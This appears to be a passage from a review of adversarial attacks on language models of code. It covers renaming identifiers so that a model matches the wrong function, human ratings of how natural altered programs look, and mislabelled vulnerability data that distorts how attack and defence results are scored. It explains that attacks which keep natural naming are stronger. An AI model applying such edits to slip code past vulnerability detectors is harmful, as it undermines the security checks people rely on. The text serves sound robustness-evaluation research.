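Natural names can also make an attack stronger. Wang and colleagues gave large language models a description and a list of functions, and asked which function matched. The attack had given two of the wrong functions new names. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on Python fell from 96% to 81% when the attack kept the original naming style, but only to 93% when it did not. The naming style made almost no difference for CodeT5+. A test with strange names could therefore make a large model look more robust than it is.

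Human ratings of naturalness are usually based on few programs. Duan and colleagues had twelve experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of original and altered code, covering ten programs for each combination of attack, task and model. The raters found Strike's programs natural and CODA's less so, and they agreed reasonably well (0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and recommend that studies measure naturalness, readability and the share of altered programs that compile, and that they publish their checking tools.

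Even when a transformation is correct, a wrong label can make the result misleading. Risse and Böhme's check showed that many functions labelled as vulnerable are not. Suppose a model calls one of those functions vulnerable, and an edit changes its answer to "safe". The experiment records a successful attack, although the new answer is right. If a defence then changes the answer back to "vulnerable", the experiment counts that mistake as a successful defence.
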